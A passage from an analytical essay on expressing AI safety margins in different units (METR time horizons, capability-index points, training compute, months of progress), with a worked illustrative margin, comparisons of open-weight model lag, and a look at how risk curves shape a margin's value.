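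This leaves little data for the newest models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of that interval depends on extending the curve beyond the data. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In early September, Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to the chart.

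*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a more recent paper, estimates a different quantity, the length of task OpenAI's newest flagship can complete without writing out its reasoning. It puts that horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. The model completed nearly all of the tasks in that set too.

Some of the noise cancels when a developer compares models tested on the same tasks, since an unusually easy set raises the estimates for all of them. A threshold set at two doublings above a named model is therefore less affected by noise than a threshold of 20 hours. A threshold in hours also needs to name the edition of the task suite, just as a threshold on the capability index needs to name the edition of the index. The January revision of the suite lengthened GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and shortened the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

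### Few tasks and many fields

*How to game the METR plot* objects that frontier models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The task topics were also public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, so a company could improve its result by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes.

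A METR employee replied in the comments that very different curves produce the same exponential trend. A lead author on the original paper later wrote for METR that the long-run slope was always more important than any one model's horizon, and that he couldn't say whether the true horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. These points are a good defense of the trend, and so of a growth allowance in doublings. But they don't help with the starting point, because a margin is the distance between one model and a threshold.

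METR agrees that horizons differ widely between fields. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software. For computer tasks that require seeing the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a difference of five to seven doublings. A threshold of "eight hours" therefore means little unless the developer specifies the kind of work.

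The UK AI Security Institute's separate hacking horizons suit a threshold on cyberattacks better than METR's main series, which mixes security with other software work. A narrower series still needs accurate measurements of how long the tasks take people. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for a single collection of mathematical programming problems and found that each model's value was sensitive to the choice of human baseline.

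### Human time and difficulty

Doublings are equal steps of capability only if each doubling of the time people need makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data from 26 models. They fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, relating the logarithm of human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly straight over much of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in capability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's formula with a shared β.

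The flat stretch lies below the horizons of current frontier models, so it has little effect on a margin between 5 and 20 hours. It matters more for growth estimates based on past models. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so a trend that starts there includes several doublings that required relatively little new capability. Nobody knows whether another flat stretch exists among tasks longer than those in the suite.

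A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* questioned whether a doubling of the horizon means anything. Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon, but the two models' overall success rates were about 75% and 70%. A skeptic could describe a year of exponential growth as a rise of ten percentage points. The METR employee explained that the tasks are spread roughly evenly across the logarithm of human time, so steady gains in success rate produce repeated doublings. The scale's spacing therefore depends partly on which tasks METR built. On a suite with many five-hour tasks, the same rise in overall success rate would correspond to a smaller change in horizon.

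People also disagree about whose completion times to use. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, criticizes the tasks as contrived and the human testers as a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes the testers as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. It accepts that they lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project, who would often be faster. It also accepts that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. If every human time were too long by the same factor, a margin measured in doublings would stay the same, provided the developer set the threshold from the same timings. The margin would change if the developer instead based the threshold on how long experienced criminals take to carry out real attacks.

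### Cost in place of time

In July 2026 METR proposed an expenditure horizon, which replaces human hours with money. It applies to problems where the goal is to improve a number, such as the running time of a program. Agents currently tend to make faster progress than people on small budgets but fall behind as the budget grows. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement, and above it people are more cost-effective.

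The measure addresses two weaknesses of the time horizon. Pass-or-fail scoring discards partial progress, and the time horizon does not fully specify how much a tester may spend on tokens and experiments. An expenditure curve shows a developer how much an attacker would gain with ten times the budget, and that gain is part of the elicitation shortfall.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave agents access to the code and powerful computers, and spent more than $10,000. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but repeated measurements showed only random variation.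 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

These results come from six runs on one problem, and METR warns that its estimate of human costs could be far off. A model's developer may also have trained it on this competition, which would distort the result. A more basic problem for safety margins is that the two curves cross only if agents eventually fall behind people. An agent that was more cost-effective than people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, and METR notes that the same result across AI research would meet many definitions of automated AI research. A developer could therefore use dollars to track progress toward that threshold, but could not express the threshold itself in dollars.

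## Months of progress

Margins can use calendar time, as distinct from the working hours in a time horizon, to set a testing interval, such as when a developer promises to test again within six months. They can also use it as a unit of capability. For example, calling a new tool worth six months of frontier progress means that it adds as much capability as the best available models typically gain in six months.

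### Interval and unit

A promise to test every six months involves no estimate of capability. A growth allowance in points is that interval multiplied by a rate of progress, and using months as a unit reverses the calculation:

months of progress = 12 × capability difference ÷ capability gained per year

Suppose scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise 15 points a year. A threshold 15 points above the tested model is then 12 months away, and an elicitation shortfall of 5 points equals 4 months. The growth allowance needs no conversion, because a six-month interval uses up six months of margin whatever the rate. Subtracting both from the 12 months leaves 2 months for everything else.

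This only works if the developer's own models improve at the rate in the formula, so it matters whose progress sets that rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the frontier, the best models from any company, rises 0.55 units a year on its scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, which is 23 months of frontier progress, but OpenAI released them about 29 months apart. A developer planning for its next model should use its own pace. A government worried about models that anyone can download should use the pace of those models, and for a danger such as hacking, it should use the rate at which hacking skill improves.

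### Time to prepare

The best argument for the unit is that safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company needs 5 months to develop and test a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and its model is 5 index points below the threshold. The company can't tell from the points alone when to start. At 15 points a year, the gap is 4 months of progress, so the company should have started a month ago.

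AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* measures in months how far open-weight models trail the most capable models at hacking. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it. The most capable models so far have been closed, which gives defenders with access to them some "preparation time" before similar abilities spread without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated this window at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An eight-month project to secure a network might have fitted into the earlier window but would be too long for the later one.

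Months also need little explanation, whereas a lead of 8 index points would mean little to most US policymakers. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), policymakers in the US took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

### When the rate changes

The main weakness of this unit is that the pace of progress changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a break in April 2024, when the frontier's pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. The same 0.35-unit gap to a threshold therefore equals about 12 months of progress at the earlier pace and about 6 at the later one.

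In the index example above, if the pace doubled to 30 points a year, the margin would shrink from 12 months to 6 and the elicitation shortfall from 4 months to 2. The testing interval would still be 6 months, so the allowances would total 8 months and exceed the 6-month margin. A developer who had written "12 months" into a policy and never recalculated it would miss this.

METR's time horizons also sped up. They doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days on data since 2024. That estimate predates the March correction that shortened recent models' horizons. Later readings by AISI and Anthropic are close to four months. For a model three doublings below its threshold, the choice of rate matters a great deal:

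| Doubling time | Time to cover three doublings |
|---|---|
| About 7 months | 21 months |
| About 4 months | 12 months |
| 89 days | 9 months |

Changes in measurement can have a similar effect. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when it added tasks and changed its testing software (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*). At the new rate, three doublings take 13 months instead of 16. Epoch AI's index has been steadier lately. One estimate gives about 15 points a year after April 2024, and a later one, with data up to September 2026, gives 14. Switching between those two rates changes a 12-month margin by less than a month.

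Even without a break, the rate itself is uncertain. The estimate is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so a gap of exactly 0.35 units could equal 6.3 to 9.3 months of progress.

Forecasters disagree about how the rate will change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making forecasts that seemed much too conservative only a month later. The older trend implied a longest horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's estimate for an early Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May.

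A developer may also learn too late that progress has sped up. In simulations with moderate noise, the detection method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* took two to three months to detect that progress had become twice as fast. After such a speedup, a six-month margin lasts three months, so it could be nearly gone before anyone confirmed the change. Gaps in the data could lengthen the delay, since METR warns that it may measure a new model late or skip it. It is safer to record the margin in points or doublings and recalculate the months whenever someone publishes a new rate.

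### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. But at 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points should correspond to six to seven months of progress.

The difference comes from how Epoch AI decides when one model has caught up with another. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. The open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of fits to resampled data. Requiring the open model to have the higher best estimate instead would lengthen the lag to six months, close to what the formula gives.

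Both rules have drawbacks. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has an index value of 149.94, with an interval almost 10 points wide. Under the stricter rule, it has not caught up with GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier and which has a value of 150.00. The difference of 0.06 points is far too small to support that conclusion. The lenient rule avoids this problem, but it counts models as equal when the evidence only fails to show a difference. It is the more cautious choice for defenders, because using it means assuming they have less time.

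The choice of tests matters even more. The table shows how far each of two open models trailed the closed models it matched, measured by release date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the other model.

| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | about 2 months | 2 months or less, for coding |
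| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | – | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | about 8 months | 6 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of contest mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively for public tests. It adds that leading developers of closed models don't always release their best ones, which would also make the measured lag too short.

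An eight-month lead can be a large difference in capability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which corresponds to more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

A model's lag in one field is also poor evidence of its lag in another. Axios reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

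A margin depends on future progress, which a lag doesn't measure. If open models match the frontier of four months ago, they will reach today's frontier in four months only if they repeat the progress that closed models have just made. AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it had seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, that puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind on the cyber version of Epoch's index.

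### Years of learning

Education researchers have already argued over a unit of this kind. They usually state a school program's effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) gives the example of a program with an effect of 0.13, a number that means little to most readers. Dividing it by typical yearly growth leads to the claim that students gained 1.22 years of learning in one school year.

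The RAND researchers compared this method with three others: comparison with known effects, change in percentile rank, and change in the chance of reaching a set score. They used six criteria:

- ease of interpretation
- transparent and valid assumptions
- little added statistical uncertainty
- results within a plausible range
- consistent results from different ways of calculating
- no loss of useful information

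Percentiles performed best and years of learning performed worst. The only strength of years of learning was that it was easy to interpret, and a major problem was that students don't learn at a constant rate. Typical growth in reading falls from 1.52 standard deviations between kindergarten and first grade to 0.06 in the last year of high school. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations equals less than a tenth of a year of learning at the first rate and more than two years at the second.

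The researchers then applied six estimates of typical growth to data from schools that had adopted personalized learning. For reading in grades 1 to 10, the same effect ranged from 0.23 to 1.13 additional years. In 11th grade, where growth was close to zero, the results ranged from a loss of 276 years to a gain of 37. Measured in percentiles, the same students dropped 8 or 9 points.

The unit has defenders. NWEA's *Learning during COVID-19* cites a study in which teachers found months of progress one of the most informative ways to report a program's effect, though the paper also describes serious disadvantages. *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (2019) estimates that students gain 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations of literacy in an ordinary year, and uses this estimate to explain results to policymakers. Researchers at the University at Buffalo proposed a version that allows for different rates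 of learning at different ages. The equivalent for AI would be a separate rate for each period and field.

Several of RAND's criticisms apply to AI. A developer that reports a margin in months should publish the rate of progress it used, the source of that rate, and its error. If progress nearly stopped, a gap of a few points could convert to decades, much like the 11th-grade results. So far the opposite error has been more dangerous, because AI progress has sped up and an old rate makes the threshold look further away than it is.

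The recommended alternative, percentiles, is harder to apply to AI, because a percentile needs a large reference population and a model's rank among other models would not show how close it is to a dangerous level. In AI, months also measure how long a company has to finish its safeguards before its models reach the threshold, whereas in schools a "year of learning" only illustrates the size of an effect.

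### New methods in the trend

A frontier trend already includes the gains from many of the enhancement methods that developers invent during the period it covers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the gains from long reasoning are part of the measured rate. The paper also estimates that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5.

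Suppose a developer allows 0.275 units for six months of frontier growth, then adds a separate enhancement allowance of 0.15 units for better algorithms over the same six months. The total of 0.425 units equals 9.3 months of frontier progress, although the next test is only six months away. The extra 3.3 months count algorithmic improvements that the allowance for frontier growth already includes.

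The developer may still need an enhancement allowance, depending on which model the margin covers. For an untested successor, the trend includes general advances but may leave out specialized tools, such as attack software for one kind of network, so a smaller allowance for those tools would still make sense. A finished model gains nothing from the training of its successors, so the developer should drop the growth allowance and estimate enhancement directly. The figure of 0.3 units a year is a poor guide for that estimate because it includes better ways to train a model from scratch. A company that keeps one model on the market while training the next needs to check a margin for each.

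## Converting between units, with a worked margin

To add an allowance in months to one in benchmark points, a developer needs a conversion rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is the main source of such rates because it relates its capability scale to both training compute and METR's time horizons. This makes its capability units convenient for adding allowances.

### From compute to capability to task length

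For models that share the same algorithms and data, the researchers assumed that capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here, b reflects the quality of the training recipe, and k is the capability gained when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. They had enough data for three families of Meta's models, each with four models. k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and they used an average of 0.168. At that rate, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units, a little over a third of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value because it implies much faster algorithmic progress than earlier studies found, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

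For task length, they took the models with published METR horizons, fitted a line to a random 60% of them, and checked it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with data from only about ten models.

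Under this formula, doubling the horizon takes ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.188 units. Together, the two formulas imply that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.387), or about 4.2.

The two fixed points of the public Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, link it to the original scale. The models are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit equals about 24 points. A doubling of the horizon should therefore correspond to about 4.5 points, close to Epoch AI's rough figure of 5 for when the index launched.

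The table puts these rates together, using k = 0.168 and the frontier's average growth of 0.55 units a year.

| Change | Capability units | Index points | Training compute | Time horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 0.39 | 9.2 | ×10 | ×4.2 | 8.4 |
| One doubling of the horizon | 0.19 | 4.5 | ×3.1 | ×2 | 4.1 |
| One year at the frontier | 0.55 | 13 | ×26 | ×7.6 | 12 |

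METR's 2024 protocol allowed a fourfold scale-up of a model with a horizon below one hour but did not specify how much the horizon would grow. At these rates, it would grow about 2.4-fold, so a horizon just under one hour would become almost two and a half hours. The factor would be 1.9 with the lowest of the three slopes and 2.8 with the highest.

### A direct estimate from compute to task length

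The post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's horizons directly against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, without using the capability scale. It finds that ten times the compute goes with a horizon about five times as long (R² = 0.73). The factor falls to 3.2 when the fit uses only four GPT models.

Fivefold and 4.2 measure different things, although they look like a good match. The post could not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line through all of them includes some of the effect of better algorithms in the effect of compute.

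*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also fitted a line like this through every model with a compute estimate and got a slope of 0.22. That slope implies a factor of 6.5 for the horizon, which is the fairer figure to compare with the post's fivefold, so the estimates agree less well than they first appear to. The slope within families is the better choice for a compute-equivalent gain, because that gain is defined as the extra compute the same training recipe would need.

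### Reference families and human ability

A margin expressed in compute also needs a reference training recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) summarizes benchmark results with a few components that, within certain model families, rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A developer can use this relationship as a compute-equivalent scale by picking one family and describing any other model by the compute at which that family would match it.

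The conversion to compute depends heavily on which model family is used. The 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to about 190 times the compute at the LLaMA 2 slope and about 6,300 times at the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* converts effective compute into human ability. Its author guesses that each tenfold increase could give three times as many copies of a model, running 1.25 times as fast, with each copy ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. The 1,000th-best software engineer, for example, would become the 50th-best. The author prefers a version that replaces the gain in rank with a rise of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability within a profession.

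That figure comes partly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 (0.5 on the SAT and 1.2 on the LSAT) and probably had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparisons of OpenAI's reasoning models on programming and mathematics contests gave similar results. The post also considers brain size and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which suggest two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase. It describes itself as speculative and concerns systems that already match top human experts, so it is a weak basis for a novice-level threshold.

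Redwood Research also estimates that a year of overall progress multiplies effective compute by about 15. The rates in the table give a factor of 26, and Anthropic used 9 in its illustration. For a six-month growth allowance, these factors become about 3.9, 5.1 and 3, respectively.

### A worked margin

The following example is illustrative and describes no real model. A developer has four allowances, each in a different unit:

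- Growth: the next assessment is six months away. At 0.55 units a year, that is 0.275 units.
- Elicitation shortfall: better prompting would raise a benchmark score from 40% to 50%. This is a rise of 0.405 logits. With an assumed slope of 3, it equals 0.405 / 3 ≈ 0.135 units.
- Post-release enhancement: new tools would bring a fivefold compute-equivalent gain, worth 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.270 units.
- Measurement noise: the model's true horizon may be twice the estimate, which is 0.188 units.

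The slope of 3 is plausible because it falls between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are about 1.9 and 5 when converted to this scale. A factor of two for noise is also realistic, because even after METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. The example assumes that the growth trend doesn't already include the new tools, and that the effects add on the capability scale.

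| Allowance | Capability units | Training compute | Time horizon | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.275 | ×5.1 | ×2.8 | 6.0 |
| Elicitation shortfall | 0.135 | ×2.2 | ×1.6 | 2.9 |
| Enhancement | 0.270 | ×5.0 | ×2.7 | 5.9 |
| Measurement noise | 0.188 | ×3.1 | ×2.0 | 4.1 |
| Total | 0.868 | ×175 | ×25 | 19 |

The totals for units and months are sums, while those for compute and horizon are products. The total is slightly more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer comes to about 0.30 units, a third of the margin required in this example.

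For a model with a measured horizon of one hour, this margin would require a threshold of at least 25 hours. That is close to the length of the longest task in METR's suite, so the developer would have trouble checking whether a later model had reached the threshold.

### Changing the conversion rates

The three model families gave slopes between 0.12 and 0.20. Recalculating the margin at each end changes the totals in opposite directions:

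| Slope k | Capability units | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.79 | ×730 | ×18.5 |
| 0.168 | 0.87 | ×175 | ×25 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | ×100 | ×30 |

At a low slope, each tenfold increase in compute adds less capability. The fivefold enhancement is worth 0.19 units instead of 0.27, so the total falls in capability units and in task length. The other three allowances, which weren't originally measured in compute, come to 0.598 units. Producing that much capability takes about 146 times as much compute at the low slope and about 20 times as much at the high one. The enhancement stays at exactly 5 in both cases, so the total compute factors are 730 and 100.

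The compute total therefore varies sevenfold, while the horizon total varies only 1.6-fold, because three allowances must be converted at the uncertain rate to get a total in compute and only one to get a total in task length. A developer can limit this error by choosing a common unit to which most of the allowances can be converted without using the least certain rate.

The benchmark's slope has a smaller effect. With WeirdML's slope instead of the assumed 3, the elicitation allowance would be 0.21 units and the total 0.95. With ARC-AGI's slope, the allowance would be 0.08 and the total 0.81.

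Faster progress raises the total allowance in units but lowers it in months. If the frontier advances at 0.689 units a year, its pace after the spring of 2024, growth over six months rises from 0.275 to about 0.345 units, which raises the total from 0.87 to 0.94 units. Measured in months of progress, the total falls from 19 to 16. The allowance for growth until the next assessment stays at six months, but the other three allowances, which total 0.593 units, shrink from 13 months to 10 because each month now brings more capability.

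The threshold also gets closer in time, so the smaller number of months doesn't mean the developer is safer. If the threshold is one unit above the tested model, the time to spare falls from 2.9 months to 1.1.

### Separating shifts from random errors

The sum of 0.868 treats the first three allowances as exact and the fourth as pure error. A more careful calculation gives every allowance an expected shift and a range of uncertainty. In the table below, the range for growth is the published 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, and the other ranges are assumptions.

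| Source | Expected shift | 95% range, either side | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.275 | 0.055 | 0.45 to 0.67 units a year |
| Elicitation shortfall | 0.135 | 0.135 | A true rise of 0 to 20 points |
| Enhancement | 0.270 | 0.116 | A true gain of 2.5 to 10 times |
| Measurement noise | 0 | 0.188 | Half to twice the measured horizon |

The expected shifts add up to 0.681 units. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, their ranges combine to 0.265. The margin is then 0.945 units, equivalent to about 280 times the compute, 33 times the task length, or 21 months.

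This is larger than the first total, even though the random errors now partly cancel, because the first version left no room for error in three of the four estimates. If all the errors moved together, the ranges would add to 0.494 and the margin would be 1.175 units, equal to about 1,100 times the compute or 26 months. The right margin probably lies between these two cases.

Better data on the horizon would help more than better data on growth. Halving the error in the horizon would cut the combined range from 0.265 to 0.209, while removing all uncertainty about growth would cut it only to 0.259. Uncertainty about k also has little effect as long as the total stays in capability units, because k enters only through the enhancement. If the total were converted into compute, uncertainty about k would affect all of it.

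### The horizon formula and later models

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives 181 minutes. METR's original estimate was 138 minutes, and its January 2026 table gives 214. The formula was about 30% too high on the older tasks, which it was fitted to, and is about 15% too low on the newer ones. A 15% difference is less than 0.05 units, or about a month of progress.

The formula is less accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it gives 37 minutes and METR measured about an hour. That error equals 0.13 units, as much as the whole elicitation allowance in the worked example. For o3, the formula gives 108 minutes and METR measured 90.

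A newer fit uses Anthropic's internal capability index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's post, takes the index values from a graph in Anthropic's system cards and relates them to METR's time horizons. The R² is above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. The fit predicts 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and 80% horizons of 2.6 and 5.5 hours.

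The prediction of 40.3 hours falls within METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, but the interval is wide enough that many other predictions would too. The post suggests comparing the 80% horizons instead, which fall within the range that METR's tasks can measure. A very high R² is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any two measures that rise steadily from one model to the next will correlate strongly.

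A model's measured time horizon depends on the tasks used. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons from the WeirdML benchmark and puts GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, four times METR's figure. The ratio between two models' horizons is more stable. From a 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the WeirdML horizon grew about 36-fold, or 5.2 doublings, while the conversion formula gives 5.6. The interval for GPT-4's WeirdML horizon runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it still favors converting differences between models over converting a single model's horizon.

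Other evidence suggests the conversion rate may not be constant. If a fixed number of capability units always doubled the horizon, both measures would speed up by the same proportion at the same time. Epoch AI found that its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October. These accelerations are hard to date precisely, so noise may explain part of the difference.

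The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian suggests why the formula works as well as it does. They estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these ability scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own, better-fitting model were. METR's horizons may therefore behave more like ability scores than like task lengths. If so, a capability index would predict them well even where the link between ability and human time is uneven, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes.

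A fitted line is not exactly reversible. The researchers fitted theirs to predict horizons from capability, but the worked example uses it in reverse to convert an error in the horizon into capability units. With an R² of 0.85, a line fitted to predict capability from horizons would make a doubling of the horizon worth about 0.16 units instead of 0.188. The larger value is more cautious here.

### Released models and single enhancements

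All of these rates come from comparing one released model with another. A new generation usually has more compute, better data and better post-training at once, so its knowledge, programming and performance on long tasks improve together. A single enhancement may change only one of these abilities.

Among children aged 5 to 15, taller children read better because height and reading ability both increase with age. Height therefore predicts reading ability well, but increasing a child's measured height with thick-soled shoes doesn't improve their reading. Similarly, a search tool may raise a model's scores on factual questions without helping it finish a long programming task, and software that keeps an agent organized may help with the programming task without raising those scores.

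In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, changing the agent software altered the model's horizon by more than a factor of 2.7. The conversion formula treats that as 0.27 units of capability, or a fivefold difference in training compute, although the underlying model was the same. Converting in the other direction can mislead just as easily. In the worked example, the fivefold enhancement lengthens the horizon 2.7 times only because models that differ fivefold in training compute tend to have horizons that differ by that much.

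Even between released models, the relationship is loose for individual skills. The Claude models, for example, are strong at coding but weak at vision. The correlations between benchmarks that Epoch AI reports also describe differences among whole models, so they don't show the effect of adding a tool to one of them.

A developer can test the conversion by running the same model with and without the enhancement, on both a benchmark and a set of timed tasks. In the worked example, better prompting that raises the score from 40% to 50% should lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.6. If the horizon doesn't change, or triples, the general conversion rate is wrong for that technique, and the developer should use the measured effect on whichever test better reflects the danger.

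## What each unit assumes about risk

A developer keeps a margin to limit harm, but the width of the worked margin, 0.868 capability units, doesn't show how much harm it prevents. *Safety Cases* sets the goal of keeping the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe before its next reassessment below an acceptable limit, for example 0.1%, with lower limits for worse catastrophes. If R(C) is that chance for a model with capability C, the value of a margin depends on the shape of R.

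### Smooth, sharp and leveling risk

Take a threshold at which the risk is 1% a year, and let x be a model's distance from it in index points, with negative values below the threshold. Three invented curves pass through (almost exactly) the same point:

- Smooth growth: R = 1% × 2^(x/5). Risk doubles with every 5 points.
- Sharp rise: R = 2% × σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. Risk is close to zero until just below the threshold, then climbs to nearly 2% within a few points.
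- Leveling off: R = 1.02% × σ((x + 20)/5). Most of the rise happens well below the threshold, and after that something other than AI limits attackers.

| Position of the model | Smooth growth | Sharp rise | Leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points below the threshold | 0.25% | 0.0001% | 0.90% |
| 5 points below | 0.50% | 0.013% | 0.97% |
| At the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 points above | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.01% |

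Keeping a model 10 points below the threshold, rather than at it, divides the risk by 4 on the smooth curve, by about 11,000 on the sharp curve, and by only 1.1 on the leveling curve. In the last case, the developer would do better to work on strengthening whatever still limits attackers.

Small mistakes also matter more if risk rises sharply. A model that ends up 2 points above the threshold instead of 2 points below carries 1.7 times the risk if risk grows smoothly and about 7 times the risk if it rises sharply.

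Measurement noise raises the average risk most on the sharp curve. Suppose a model measures 5 points below the threshold, but its true capability is equally likely to be 5 points higher or 5 points lower than measured. On the smooth curve, the average risk is then 0.63%, a little more than the 0.50% for an exact measurement. On the sharp curve it is 0.50%, which is 37 times the 0.013% in the table for an exact measurement. A developer that expects a sharp rise therefore has more reason to pay for a larger test.

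A single kind of attack can produce more than one of these shapes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its necessary steps. Imagine an attack with five steps, where AI helps with four and the fifth is manual work that succeeds 5% of the time:

| Success rate on each of the four AI-assisted steps | Success rate of the whole attack |
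|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 5% |

The chance of success first rises 39-fold, then about tenfold, then by half. It can't go above 5% until the manual step improves. A developer that measured only the first part of this curve would expect the steep rise to continue, and one that measured only the last part would conclude that AI makes little difference.

### The assumption behind each unit

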